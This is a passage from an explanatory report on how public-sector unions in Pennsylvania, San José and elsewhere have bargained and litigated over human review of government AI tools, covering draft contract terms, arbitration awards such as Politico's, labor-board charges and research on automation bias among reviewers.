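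Those aims do not fully match the interests of applicants. Faster processing helps a family waiting for food benefits, but the federal payment error rate leaves out wrongful rejections. A caseworker might have raised wrongful rejections anyway, and a website that explained which documents to submit could prevent some of them. Judging the group's effect on oversight would require knowing whether it ever raised a mistake that the state had no financial reason to fix.

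COMPASS is the only recorded case in which the group's input changed anything, and the state says the group helped with improvements, not that managers accepted an objection. The Inquirer's August 2026 report does not mention the group changing, delaying or stopping a use of AI. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Timeline of AI Milestones*, which runs to May 2026, also omits the group, though it lists a workshop on using AI to draft job postings.

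The group may have had little to stop, since state employees mostly use generative AI for basic tasks. It may also have settled problems in conversation before they became disputes. But it would have difficulty overseeing the whole program, because its managers came from one department, while more than 3,000 employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI by spring 2026.

The state and the union also differ on what the technology has done for staff. The state emphasizes the 95 minutes a day that pilot participants reported saving. Catanese told the Inquirer that some of his members hope AI will lighten their workload, but that some of those benefits are unclear because of how it is currently used and the limits on what data they can enter. He said most members have serious concerns about their long-term future.

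Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told the Inquirer that politicians would not enjoy announcing the failure of an AI pilot they had put time and effort into. That is a reason to expect few reversals. An employee group that only advises would have to overcome that reluctance by persuasion.

### Would the agreement help the applicant who scored 74?

If Dietz worked for Pennsylvania, her first problem would be whether the human-review clause covers her tool. The clause applies to generative AI, which the state defines as AI that can create "seemingly new or novel content". If the side letter follows that definition, the state could argue that the clause does not apply because the tool's score is a prediction. The union could answer that a written explanation attached to the score would be new content, but that argument would extend the clause to the explanation more easily than to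 the hold.

Some of the AI Pennsylvania residents already encounter may fall outside the clause for the same reason. In June 2025, the Department of Labor and Industry relaunched its unemployment chatbots with AI that matches questions to answers staff have approved in advance. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, the chatbots "do not generate novel answers" and pass other questions to a person. That design prevents invented answers, but it also lets the state argue that the chatbots are not generative AI. After the relaunch, the benefits chatbot handled about 65% more customers entirely on its own. Some of them probably got a quick answer, and others may have given up before reaching an employee.

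The Department of Human Services also uses AI to check documents that applicants upload. Between October 2025 and spring 2026, it scanned nearly 400,000 documents and flagged about 30% for problems such as blurriness or irrelevance. An unreadable pay stub can hold up an application, so an early warning is useful. But deciding that a document is irrelevant takes more judgment than deciding that it is blurry, and a wrong warning could send someone looking for paperwork they don't need. The state did not report in its announcement how often the flags were wrong.

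The joint group is the agreement's most useful source of information because it could ask about that. Caseworkers who open the flagged documents could tell managers when the tool misreads a common form. In return, they would need the error rate from management, but none of the reported terms gives them a right to it. Heartland Community College's faculty won a clearer right to documents for their committee.

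It is also unclear how much authority Dietz would have. If the clause covered her tool, she could argue that overseeing and guiding its output meant releasing an application when the score was wrong. She would have a weaker case if her supervisor then marked her down for releasing too many, because the reported terms include no protection from reprisal.

The state requires training before employees use generative AI, and another 6,500 were enrolled by spring 2026. The training covers safe and responsible use in general. Sharma asks whether reviewers learn enough to spot "subtle or nonobvious errors", which is a harder skill and probably a different one for each tool. Reviewers also need time to check for such errors. The 95 minutes saved each day could allow a lot of careful checking, but when the state announced the savings, it said they would let employees get more done and serve more residents.

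## What happened to a human-oversight clause at San José's bargaining table?

Pennsylvania's caseworkers won a duty to oversee AI, but no clear right to reject its output. IFPTE Local 21, a union in San José, California, explicitly asked for that right. Its proposal *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Change*, submitted on March 19, 2026, would have let city employees override automated recommendations without being disciplined. The city's replies between April 9 and June 4 offered meetings, a rule on employment decisions and some help before layoffs, but no override right. In October, the two sides reached a tentative deal that includes AI safeguards, but the final wording does not seem to be publicly available.

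Local 21 represents San José's engineers and architects, maintenance supervisors and management staff, who fill about 1,100 full-time positions, according to the City of San José's *Labor Relations Information*. The Municipal Employees' Federation (AFSCME Local 101) is larger, and its members include code enforcement inspectors, planners and librarians, according to the City's *Municipal Employees' Federation (MEF)*. It therefore probably represents more of the people who deal directly with residents. It was also bargaining at the time, and it submitted an AI proposal with the same title on the same day as Local 21. The two unions may have shared a draft, since AFSCME Local 101 appears as "the Union" at one point in Local 21's text.

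AFSCME's package would have banned the use of AI to replace workers, limited its use in hiring and monitoring, and created a joint committee to review systems before the city introduced them, according to San José Spotlight. John Tucker, a senior representative of the union, said that critical mistakes were likely when managers pushed technology on staff without asking the people who do the work. He was especially worried about call-center chatbots, whose errors can create more work for employees. The same errors would hurt residents who call, so residents and employees largely share an interest in preventing them. A city official replied that AI helped a large city with limited staff maintain services, and that employees did not have to use it.

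### The March proposal

Local 21 wanted a say before the city chose a system. Its proposal would have required the city to give 180 days' written notice before asking vendors for bids, and to bargain over the selection and testing of the technology as well as its effects. The city could not have started procurement, run a pilot or engaged a vendor until those talks ended. If the city left out required information, the notice period would have stopped running.

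This would have solved the timing problem that Washington's unions complained about, but it was a lot to ask. California law probably does not require a city to bargain over which system it buys, and the proposal's list of covered technologies included "digital workflow automation platforms", so the city might have had to wait six months to request bids for fairly ordinary office software.

The proposal also called for a joint committee to review AI systems, with paid time for the union's members to attend. The city's side would have included "community members", whereas none of the signed agreements described earlier gives the public a seat. But the city would have chosen these members and could have picked people unlikely to challenge it.

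The committee's reviews would have covered the data a system used, its outputs and any observed errors. The union could have consulted independent experts, and the city would have had to make reasonable efforts to provide information about known limitations and error rates. Someone like Carol Dietz would need that information to judge her scoring tool. But the city's obligation was subject to its agreements with vendors, so a confidentiality clause in a purchase contract might have blocked disclosure. The reviews would also have been limited to systems that materially affected employees.

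The proposal listed suspension as one possible response to a faulty or discriminatory system. The city and the union would first have had to agree that there was a significant problem, and then bargain over the response. CUPE's model language is much stronger because it keeps a suspect system off during the dispute.

Other parts of the proposal were about jobs. They would have barred the city from using AI to eliminate work done by union-represented employees, from laying anyone off solely because of AI, and from using AI in new programs or functions where it might take the place of future union positions. The last restriction would have protected jobs that did not exist yet, and it's hard to see how it would have improved any decision about a resident.

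### How far the override right went

The March text allowed employees to override any automated recommendation, including those about the public, "when necessary to perform their duties".

Suppose Dietz worked for San José, and a tool like hers scored applications for a city rent-assistance program. If the tool recommended holding an application and she thought the score was wrong, she could release the application, and her supervisor could not discipline her solely for exercising her judgment. The wording quoted earlier from the University of Michigan librarians' agreement does not include this protection.

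The clause still had three gaps. It barred discipline but did not mention evaluations, so the supervisor might have been able to lower Dietz's rating for releasing too many applications. The word "solely" would have let the city discipline her for an override combined with something else, such as slow work. The city could also have argued that an automatic hold was an action and not a recommendation.

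The proposal also set no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation, though it promised paid training and let the committee discuss heavier workloads and unreasonable productivity expectations. Dietz could still have had the full right to override the tool without having time to work out when she should.

### Three months of drafts

The city answered on April 9 with the one-page *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026), which replaced the union's proposed contract article with a side letter. In the letter, the city cited its existing AI policy, added a rule that AI could not be the "sole determining factor" in hiring, promotion, discipline or evaluation, and promised one meeting a year with a senior official from the technology department.

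On May 7, the union cut its proposal from eight pages to two. The second version of *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Change* (2026) dropped the committee, the system reviews, the independent experts and any mention of suspension. The union no longer asked to bargain over the choice of system, and it sought notice only "prior to implementation", with no set number of days. It kept the ban on using AI to eliminate union work, the ban on layoffs and the override right, which it broadened slightly by letting employees use it "where appropriate" instead of "when necessary".

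The union may have shortened its text to make agreement easier, or it may have concluded that the city would never accept the committee. Either way, it gave up nearly all the provisions that would have told employees how often a system was wrong. It kept most of the job protection and employees' authority to override a system when they noticed a mistake. These choices don't fit especially well with the view that the union mainly wanted scrutiny of AI, or with the view that it mainly wanted to protect jobs. A union interested only in jobs could have dropped the override right too, but one that cared most about accuracy would probably have fought harder to get the error rates.

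The city's second *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026), dated May 21, added promises to consider retraining and reassignment before AI-related layoffs and to meet with the union twice a year to discuss which job classifications AI might affect.

A week later, the City of San José's *City Comprehensive Package Proposal C* (2026) added a sentence about accuracy. It called AI a tool that employees may use, but said they "shall remain ultimately responsible" for the accuracy and quality of their work. This is nearly the reverse of an override right, since employees would be responsible for errors without an express right to reject the output that contained them. They could sensibly argue that they cannot be responsible for accuracy unless they may correct mistakes, but it would have been easier for the city to include the right in the proposal.

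The City of San José's *City Comprehensive Package Proposal D* (2026), dated June 4, replaced the promise to "consider" retraining with a firmer promise to use it as far as the city's resources and operational needs allowed. The city could rely on that exception if it was short of money.

| Term | Union, March 19 | City, April 9 | Union, May 7 | City, May 21 | City, June 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
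| Notice | 180 days before procurement | None | Before implementation | None | None |
| Power to delay | No procurement or testing until talks end | None | No implementation until talks end | None | None |
| Committee | Joint committee with system reviews | Annual meeting | None | Annual meeting; twice-yearly talks on job classifications | Same as May 21 |
| Override | Yes, "when necessary" | None | Yes, "where appropriate" | None | None; employees responsible for accuracy |
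| Employment decisions | AI not the sole factor; human review of vendor systems' results | AI not the sole factor | AI not the sole factor | AI not the sole factor | AI not the sole factor |
| Layoffs | None solely because of AI | Not mentioned | None solely because of AI | City will consider retraining first | City will use retraining first, if resources allow |
| Enforcement | Grievance over AI's use or effects | Not stated | Grievance over employment decisions; others not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

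Employment decisions were the only subject on which the two sides agreed early. The March text had gone further on that subject and would have barred vendors' systems from making or "substantially" determining such decisions without human review by management. That requirement is harder to satisfy with a quick signature than a clause that only bars using AI as the sole basis for a decision.

Of the terms left after the union's cuts, only the override right could directly change the outcome for a resident. Notice and delay might have helped residents indirectly if the union had used the talks to ask about accuracy. Every promise the city added to its own drafts concerned employees. The city's offer mentioned decisions about the public only by citing the AI policy.

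### Could the union enforce the city's AI policy?

San José's AI policy, adopted in June 2024, prohibits fully automated decisions that "substantially impact the rights or safety of individuals" without meaningful human oversight. It covers residents as well as employees, so it applies to more people than the employment rule in the city's side letter. A tool that rejected rent-assistance applications with no human involved would almost certainly violate the policy.

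The harder case is a tool whose rejections an employee approves in bulk. The policy does not define "meaningful", so the city could say the employee's approval was enough. It could also say a temporary hold does not substantially affect anyone's rights, even though a hold could cause a family to miss a rent payment.

Several other rules in the policy resemble what the union wanted. Employees must have new systems reviewed for risk, and vendors must supply technical documentation on request. In the version attached to the May 28 package, staff who learn that AI has caused harm must report it within 24 hours to their supervisor, the city's digital privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations. But all of this information goes to management, and the policy gives the union no right to see it.

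Under the policy's shutdown rule, the city must stop using a system if staff or the privacy officer determine that it no longer provides "a positive outcome to the City", unless the chief information officer makes an exception. On paper, this rule is easier to trigger than the union's suspension clause, which needed both sides to agree. But the test is whether the city benefits, so a tool that saved a great deal of staff time while wrongly rejecting some residents might well pass.

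City officials enforce the policy. Employees who violate it risk discipline, including dismissal, and vendors risk a claim for breach of contract. The policy gives a resident harmed by a violation no right to a new decision. The chief information officer and the city manager approve the policy, so they could presumably weaken it later.

Putting the policy in a side letter could make some parts of it harder to weaken. In the city's drafts, the parties "agree to the attached changes" that add employment decisions to the list of prohibited uses. If the city later deleted that addition, the union would have a good argument that the city had broken the agreement. But the drafts only describe the ban on fully automated decisions as part of the current policy, without promising to keep it. The union could argue that both sides relied on that description when they signed, but the city could reply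 that it had only stated a fact.

Even the agreed changes would take effect only after "agreement by all recognized bargaining units", and then as soon as practicable. San José has 12 units, any of which could hold up a rule that Local 21 had already accepted. Five of them, including the police officers and firefighters, have contracts that run into 2027 or 2028.

The AI drafts do not say whether employees could file a grievance if the city broke the side letter. The City of San José's *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #12* (2026), a draft side letter on voluntary furloughs from the same negotiations, expressly puts the furlough program outside any contract and exempts it from grievances. The union could argue that the city knew how to exclude grievances and did not do so for AI. That argument is reasonable, but a sentence allowing grievances would be much safer.

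The grievance procedure also differs between units. According to the City of San José's *Memorandum of Agreement* for 2023–2026, managers' grievances follow the city's policy manual, and the contract has no grievance or arbitration article. The union's March proposal sent AI disputes to Article 21, which in the managers' contract covers emergency activations. The May version referred instead to the grievance procedure "set forth in this Agreement", which would not have solved the problem for managers. Local 21 had also proposed changes to the grievance procedure in February, so a new contract might fill this gap.

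AFSCME Local 101 has a stronger remedy because its contract allows arbitration. AFSCME's *WE WON! Union Arbitration Victory Secures Backpay for Fire Dispatchers* describes a case in which an arbitrator enforced the contract. The city had stopped paying dispatchers a 3.75% certification premium for hours beyond 40 a week, although the contract said eligible employees "shall receive" it. The arbitrator ordered back pay with interest. A promise to "consider" retraining would be far less useful in arbitration, because the city could comply by considering retraining and then deciding against it.

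The city may also contest whether a dispute belongs in arbitration. It did so when AFSCME filed a grievance over a change to the city's flexible workplace program, which required some employees to come to the office four days a week instead of three. If the city broke its AI policy, it could similarly argue that the policy was not part of the contract.

### From the last offer to a tentative deal

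The June 4 package tied the AI side letter to pay, and the union had to accept all of it or none. The city treated every union proposal left out of the package as rejected. It offered raises of 3%, 2.75% and 2.5% over three years and projected a budget shortfall of nearly $95 million over the same period. The city made its last, best and final offer to the engineers' unit on June 11, according to the City of San José's *The Association of Engineers and Architects (AEA)*. That unit and the city had reached tentative agreements on other subjects, but not on AI.

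Both unions called for mediation on June 18. PR Newswire's *Clock Ticking on San Jose Worker Contracts* (2026), a release from Local 21, criticized the city for spending on "ineffective AI companies" while proposing staff cuts in the library, public works and housing departments.

A week later, IFPTE Local 21's *What We're Fighting For* (2026) set out what the unions still wanted on AI. They wanted the city to negotiate over any use of AI in the workplace before deploying it, and not to use it to displace workers or reduce staffing. They called the city's offer of "semi-regular meetings" not enough. The flyer also said that the public deserved real protections, but it did not mention the override right. The omission may partly reflect the flyer's two-page length, but it suggests that staffing and prior negotiation had become the unions' main public demands on AI.

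The managers' expired contract helps explain the demand for "enforceable" bargaining duties, even though state law already requires cities to bargain over significant effects on working conditions. While that contract was in force, neither side could require the other to bargain over anything within the scope of representation. If the city introduced a new AI tool halfway through a three-year contract, it could cite this term and refuse to negotiate. The union could answer that the term did not allow the city to change working conditions on its own. An express duty to bargain over AI would avoid this dispute.

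The dispute over office attendance gave the unions another reason to want clearer language. They filed charges with California's Public Employment Relations Board, which hears disputes over the duty to bargain, saying the city had refused to negotiate over its 2025 attendance order. Hearings were due in the summer of 2026. If a dispute over an AI tool took as long, the tool could process applications for a year before the board ruled on whether the city should have negotiated first.

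By August, talks were at an impasse and thousands of employees were voting on whether to authorize a strike, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Thousands of San Jose city workers could go on strike* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative agreement on October 8, according to IFPTE Local 21's *Tentative Agreement Marks Progress Toward Protecting San Jose's Public Services* (2026).

KQED's *San José Averts Strike With Tentative Labor Deal*, published on October 12, reports a three-year contract with raises of 3% a year, a one-time payment of 1% and a possible further 1% in the third year. It says the deal "lays out safeguards on artificial intelligence use" and that the unions involved represent as many as 4,500 workers. KQED names AFSCME Local 101 and Local 21's management unit, but the 4,500 figure would be about right if the deal also covered Local 21's engineers and maintenance supervisors.

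KQED expected the city council to approve the deal before the end of October. As of early December 2026, neither the final AI side letter nor the results of the members' ratification vote and the council's vote seem to be publicly available. The city's June draft is a poor guide to the final letter, because the unions held out for four more months and threatened to strike. Annual raises were the 3% that Local 21 had attributed to the city's last offer, plus the one-time payment and the possible third-year increase. The unions might have won stronger AI terms in place of much more pay, or given up those terms to get the extra money.

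## What have arbitrators and labor boards done in disputes over AI?

If San José breaks its AI terms, whatever their final wording, the unions will have to enforce them. Few rulings show how such a dispute might turn out. The clearest win for a human-oversight clause came in 2025 at Politico, a private news company. In government, an Ontario arbitration board refused in 2026 to write a new AI clause for hospitals, and a dispute over chatbots at a California university ended in a settlement. A public employer cannot learn from any of these outcomes how carefully a person must review an AI system's output.

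Suppose Carol Dietz's county sets its scoring tool to automatically reject a held application if the documents don't arrive within ten days. Her union's options depend on the commitments already in the contract.

| Route | The union's case | Who may start it | What the union could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | The county broke a promise in the contract | An employee or the union, though often only the union can go on to arbitration | Compliance, and compensation for affected employees |
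| Labor board charge | The county changed working conditions without the bargaining that the law requires | Usually the union | An order to bargain, and perhaps a return to the old practice |
| Interest arbitration | Talks have failed, and the contract should contain a new term | Either side, where the law allows it or both agree | A new contract term |

The tool would probably keep running under all three. Arbitrators generally expect employees to follow a disputed order and file a grievance about it afterward, so Dietz would have to keep using the tool. California's labor board can ask a court to halt a practice while a charge is pending, but it rarely does. A union can bargain for an exception, such as CUPE's proposal to keep a suspect system off during a dispute.

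### Grievances and the Politico award

A grievance usually begins as a written complaint to a supervisor, filed by a deadline set in the contract. If managers reject it at each step, the union decides whether to pay for arbitration. If it decides to pay, the two sides choose an arbitrator.

Even an ordinary grievance can take years. In *Scarborough Health Network and Ontario Public Service Employees’ Union Local 575* (2025), a union complained that a hospital had broken one article of its contract in November 2023. The arbitrator heard the case in December 2025 and ordered the hospital to comply.

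The Politico dispute was quicker. The company's journalists belong to the PEN Guild, which ratified its first contract in 2024. According to PEN Guild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

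The union objected to two products. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice presidential debate on the homepage. According to the union, the arbitrator found that nobody edited the summaries and that Politico left factual errors uncorrected. Before the hearing, the PEN Guild had pointed to a summary that used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars. The other product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote 500-word reports for paying subscribers that cited journalists' work. No editor reviewed these either, and the arbitrator found "glaring errors".

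The arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its promises of notice, bargaining and human oversight. He also wrote that AI was clearly better for speed, but that these tools could not yet match people on accuracy and accountability. Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, according to Press Gazette.

The ruling came on November 26, 2025, about 15 months after the first grievances, and the two sides then spent months negotiating the remedy. PEN Guild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that the company agreed to close Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries. The shutdown therefore came from this later agreement, and Report-Builder seems to have stayed available until then. If Dietz's tool wrongly rejected 20 applications a week, it would wrongly reject about 1,300 during a 15-month wait for a ruling.

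### What carries over to government

No other arbitrator has to follow the Politico award, but a public-sector union could copy the contract. The contract held AI to standards the journalists already had to meet, which is its most useful feature for oversight. The journalists' union could point to a factual error or a banned phrase as evidence of a breach, without showing that either one had made anyone's job harder.

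A caseworkers' union could similarly ask for a clause requiring AI output to follow the same eligibility rules as a caseworker's decision. The union could then use a wrongly rejected application as evidence that the agency violated the clause. This would partly solve a recurring problem in public-sector bargaining, where a mistake about an applicant usually counts only if it also affects an employee.

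Getting such a clause would be harder in government. The PEN Guild's lawyer argued that the standards are part of journalists' labor rights because errors damage journalists' reputations and their relationship with readers. Dietz could say that errors make applicants distrust her, but her name isn't on the decision the way a journalist's is on an article. Unlike Politico, her employer could also cite laws that reserve decisions about technology and the organization of public services for management.

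The award also does not settle how much human review is enough. Nobody at Politico checked either product's output before it reached readers, so the arbitrator could find a breach without deciding that question. If a county's caseworkers approved automated rejections in bulk, the county would have a better defense, and the Politico award would give the union little help in arguing that "oversight" requires more than clicking to approve.

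### Charges before a labor board

A union whose contract has no AI clause can still complain that the employer introduced an AI system without bargaining. In California, the union files an unfair practice charge with the Public Employment Relations Board. The employer responds, and the board's lawyers decide whether the alleged conduct would be illegal. If it would be and the parties don't settle, an administrative law judge holds a hearing and issues a proposed decision, which either side can appeal to the board.

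Most charges never reach a hearing. The California Public Employment Relations Board's *Annual Report 2023-2024* counts 600 new charges in the year, against 69 completed hearings and 66 proposed decisions. Those hearings mostly concerned charges from earlier years, but roughly one charge in nine probably reaches a hearing. The board took an average of four months to decide appeals, but the earlier stages can take much longer. A union of University of California employees filed a charge in April 2023 over the university's failure to provide information. Administrative Law Judge Rappleye ruled for the union in July 2025, almost 28 months later.

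The board's usual remedies concern the relationship between the employer and the union. In a case that did not involve AI, an order from the California Public Employment Relations Board (2026) required the employer to post a notice of its violations and pay the union's legal fees. Unions can ask for more, as the California Faculty Association did in its charge over chatbots at Sacramento State, a campus of California State University. It asked the board to halt the bots, restore the previous division of work, and have the university read out its violations on video.

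### The chatbots at Sacramento State

The California Faculty Association represents counselors as well as professors. According to its *Unfair Practice Charge* (2025), the campus's chief AI officer, Alexander Sidorkin, told faculty leaders in October 2024 about a chatbot for students in a mental health crisis. The university had allegedly linked to it from a web page for students, explaining that AI was "better than nothing" when no counselor was available. The union also objected to a bot that interpreted its contract, sometimes wrongly, and to a plan for tutoring bots built from professors' course materials.

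The university agreed that Sidorkin had presented AI resources to supplement counseling and had offered professors tutoring bots, but it denied breaking the law. Sanchez Trevino (2025), in *California Faculty Association v. Trustees of the California State University*, replied that there had been no change to bargain over because no counseling bot had ever gone into use, and that the campus had dropped the tutoring plan when the union objected. According to CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*, Sidorkin later said he had never built a counseling bot and had only recommended ChatGPT to students who could not find a counselor.

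Emails attached to the university's reply show that an informal objection can work quickly. At 2:40 p.m. on October 10, 2024, a union representative wrote to the campus's labor relations director, threatening to file charges if the counseling bot went ahead. Within 16 minutes, the director had spoken to Sidorkin and written back that the university had to bargain over any bot that did union-represented work before anyone used it. The charge itself took 13 months to settle.

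The March 2026 settlement requires Sacramento State to meet and confer before it introduces bots or other autonomous programs whose "primary purpose" is to do union-represented work or evaluate faculty, according to CalMatters. The California Faculty Association's *Protecting our Jobs from AI!* adds that the university must notify the union of AI that affects its members' work, and had to list all instances of AI use by the end of May. The list gives the union new information, and is broader than what many unions get from a contract.

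The union says the labor board "ruled in our favor" before the settlement. But CalMatters reports that the union withdrew its complaint as part of the settlement, so any ruling was probably a preliminary one that let the case proceed. The settlement binds one campus and sets no precedent for others.

Students had an obvious interest in whether a chatbot would replace a counselor during a crisis, and the union said so, calling the plan unethical and contrary to professional standards. But its legal claim was that counseling is faculty work. The university's answer about tutoring shows the weakness of this approach. The university said the union did not represent the campus's tutors, so a tutoring bot took no work from its members. If that is right, the union might have no grounds for a charge even if a bot taught students incorrect chemistry. The settlement has a similar gap, because faculty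 work is arguably not the "primary purpose" of a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT across the university system

The same union has a larger case pending. On February 5, 2025, California State University announced an AI initiative that included a $17 million contract to give students and faculty ChatGPT. The union demanded to bargain over the initiative and filed an unfair practice charge on March 13. According to the California Faculty Association's *Unfair Practice Charge on A.I. Initiative Filed Against CSU Admin*, the university's labor relations officials did not believe the initiative affected faculty's terms of employment.

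The hearing opened in June 2026, 15 months after the charge, and was due to continue on July 23, according to the California Faculty Association's *CFA’s PERB Hearing on Management’s AI Initiative Now Underway*. As of early December, no decision seems to be publicly available. The university has renewed its contract with OpenAI for three years, at $13 million a year. A ruling for the union would now come after faculty and students have organized much of their work around the product.

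A ruling against the university might not remove ChatGPT. In an earlier dispute between the same parties over a different policy, a judge found that the university could adopt the policy without bargaining, and the union did not contest this. But the California Public Employment Relations Board agreed with the judge that the university broke the law by starting to carry out the policy before it offered to bargain over the effects on faculty health and safety. If the board treats the AI initiative the same way, the university may have to negotiate over workload or the use of professors' course materials while ChatGPT stays in place.

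The union has also proposed an AI article for its new contract. The article would require every course to have a human instructor, keep AI out of hiring, tenure and evaluation decisions, and forbid replacing faculty with AI. California State University's *Labor and Employee Relations* records that the union declared an impasse on July 9, 2026. Farzan (2026), in *Cal State faculty say strike begins February 1*, reports that faculty plan to strike on February 1 if they have no contract, after about 97% voted to authorize a strike. The talks also cover other subjects, so the union could still give up the AI article in exchange for something else.

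### The Ontario hospital award

Ontario's hospital employees can't legally strike, but they can have an arbitration board settle the terms of their next contract. In principle, this is the most powerful route to human oversight because the board could impose a human-review clause that the employer had refused, though boards are cautious about new ideas.

In *The Participating Nursing Homes and ONA*, an award for Ontario nursing homes, Kaplan (2026) explains that a board tries above all to replicate the contract the parties would have reached through free bargaining. It looks at what they have agreed to before, whether the union has shown a need for a proposed change, and whether the change is gradual. Ontario law also tells the board to consider the employer's ability to pay, possible cuts to services, the economy, comparable employees' terms, and recruitment. The law does not list accuracy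 or safety, but the board may consider anything else it finds relevant, so a union could argue that a clause would protect patients.

A union asking for a new AI clause therefore has trouble showing that the employer would have accepted it, because few comparable contracts have one. A failed attempt can also count against the union later. In the nursing homes case, the employers argued that the board should reject the nurses' main pay demand partly because the nurses had sought it for decades without winning it.

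On August 17, 2026, a three-member arbitration board chaired by Colin Johnston rejected a proposal from the Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) that would have required hospitals to notify the union whenever they anticipated using AI. The case covered 14,000 allied health and paramedical employees in 65 bargaining units at 57 hospitals, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board saw no need to change the contract's technological change article because it considered the article broad enough to cover changes related to AI.

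OPSEU failed to win one important protection. Its wording would have required a hospital to give notice when it anticipated using AI, early enough for the union to ask questions before the hospital chose a product. Technological change articles often apply only when an employer introduces a change that affects employees. A hospital could argue that such articles do not cover a tool that ranks patients for follow-up without altering anyone's duties, even if it ranks them badly.

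But OPSEU can still use the board's reason. A hospital that introduced AI and claimed the article covered only machinery would have to explain why the board was wrong. The statement may not bind an arbitrator in a later grievance, but it should be persuasive, and it applies to language that covers 57 hospitals. It also supports CUPE's advice to build on existing articles. OPSEU got more than it might have, since boards can dismiss proposals without giving a reason, as the nursing homes award did with every proposal it did not specifically address.

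The award looks more like a modest confirmation than a defeat. Only a grievance about an actual system will settle the matter, because the board was writing a contract and did not apply the article to any particular tool. Patients had little at stake either way, since the clause OPSEU lost would have given it notice of AI but no say over how the hospitals used it. The union's president, JP Hornick, said its main concerns were job losses, the replacement of job functions and the monitoring of work.

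Timing is another weakness of this route. The nursing homes case was fairly quick, at four and a half months from the notice to bargain to the award, but the hospital award came more than 16 months into a two-year contract that expires on March 31, 2027. If OPSEU finds that the old article doesn't cover a new use of AI, it can try for better wording in the next contract, but by then the hospitals may already depend on the system.

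### Why the shortage of rulings matters

Few disputes over AI in government seem to have produced a published decision about AI itself, though such disputes are not rare. The HUD case ended in an order to resume bargaining because the department had failed to answer the complaint. SEIU Local 1000's *Statement of Charge* (2026), filed in July over its contract talks with the State of California, lists AI protections among many other subjects. As of early December 2026, no public-sector award seems to be available on whether an employer broke a promise of human review.

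That absence is weak evidence that employers are keeping their promises. Most of the clauses are only a year or two old, and a grievance can take that long to resolve. Many arbitration awards also stay private unless a party releases them. Some employers probably comply because they expect a grievance if they don't, as Sacramento State's quick reply to the union suggests.

Without rulings, unions and employers have to guess how much review a promise like Pennsylvania's requires. Neither side can cite a case in which an arbitrator accepted or rejected a hasty review. The employer needs a ruling less because its system is already running, while the union has to decide whether to spend money on a grievance without a precedent to rely on.

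The shortage also makes settlements more important, and a settlement reflects bargaining power as much as the merits of the complaint. Sacramento State's faculty got a list of AI uses from the university, which maintained it had done nothing wrong. A smaller union that couldn't afford a long case might have accepted a promise to talk instead.

### Why an applicant can't bring the case

If Dietz's county broke a promise of human review, the family whose application it rejected would have the strongest reason to complain, but normally couldn't start any of these proceedings. The contract is between the county and the union, and New Jersey courts have refused to let residents enforce such agreements, even residents who depended on the service.

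Labor boards are almost as closed to the public. According to a footnote on California's charge form, an affected member of the public can file only over a violation of public-notice rules, which require unions and certain employers, including state universities, to disclose their bargaining proposals. The footnote cites no provision of the law that governs counties, and a resident could not file a charge claiming that a county's AI system had wrongly denied food benefits.

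These limits are reasonable in one respect: employers and unions settle most disputes by compromise, which would be much harder if any of several thousand applicants could reopen the deal. But the limits also give the union control of a complaint in which applicants may have more at stake than its members do. A union owes its members fair representation but has no such duty to applicants. It could drop the grievance over automatic rejections in return for a promise not to use the tool in evaluations, and the family would have no say.

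Even a complete victory for the union might not help the family. An arbitrator could order the county to have caseworkers decide all future applications but leave the old rejections in place. The union could ask for more, such as an order that caseworkers review every application the tool had rejected on its own, and it would have a good argument because the contract had promised that work to its members. The county would object to the expense, and the arbitrator might decide that the contract did not allow such a remedy. Unless the union won such an order, the family would have to appeal to the agency, where the arbitrator's finding could help show that no person had looked at the application.

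## Does a human reviewer catch the errors of a government AI system?

If the union wins its arbitration and a caseworker reviews every application before the county rejects it, she may still approve the tool's mistakes. People often accept bad automated advice, and they also overrule good advice, so complying with a human-review clause may not make the public any safer. But review sometimes works. In a large child protection trial, children did better when social workers could consult a risk score, and the social workers did not simply follow it. How well review works seems to depend largely on whether reviewers have information beyond the system's data and are free to act on it.

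### Two ways to get it wrong

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Carol Dietz would make this error if she skimmed an application that scored 20 and missed a mistake that cost the family money. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite contrary evidence, as Dietz would if she left an application on hold for missing pay stubs when the pay stubs were in the file.

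Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject advice that was right. In several American jurisdictions, judges have often overruled risk tools that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Kentucky, judges adjusted their decisions to a tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

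An agency that urges its staff to be more skeptical may reduce automation bias but also lead them to override more correct recommendations. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of oversight. Some official guidance treats a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the system as a rubber stamp, but a reviewer who overrules 10% of its recommendations may be rejecting correct ones and approving the errors.

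Checking a tool can be harder than doing the original job. Agencies usually buy a tool because it outperforms their staff in some respect, then ask the same staff to catch its errors. People also lose skills when software takes over part of their work. A caseworker who has spent three years approving a tool's scores may be worse at judging applications than when she started.

### Green's case against human-oversight rules

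Green examined 41 policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some required a human to keep discretion over the result, and some called for "meaningful" oversight. He concluded that the evidence supported none of these approaches.

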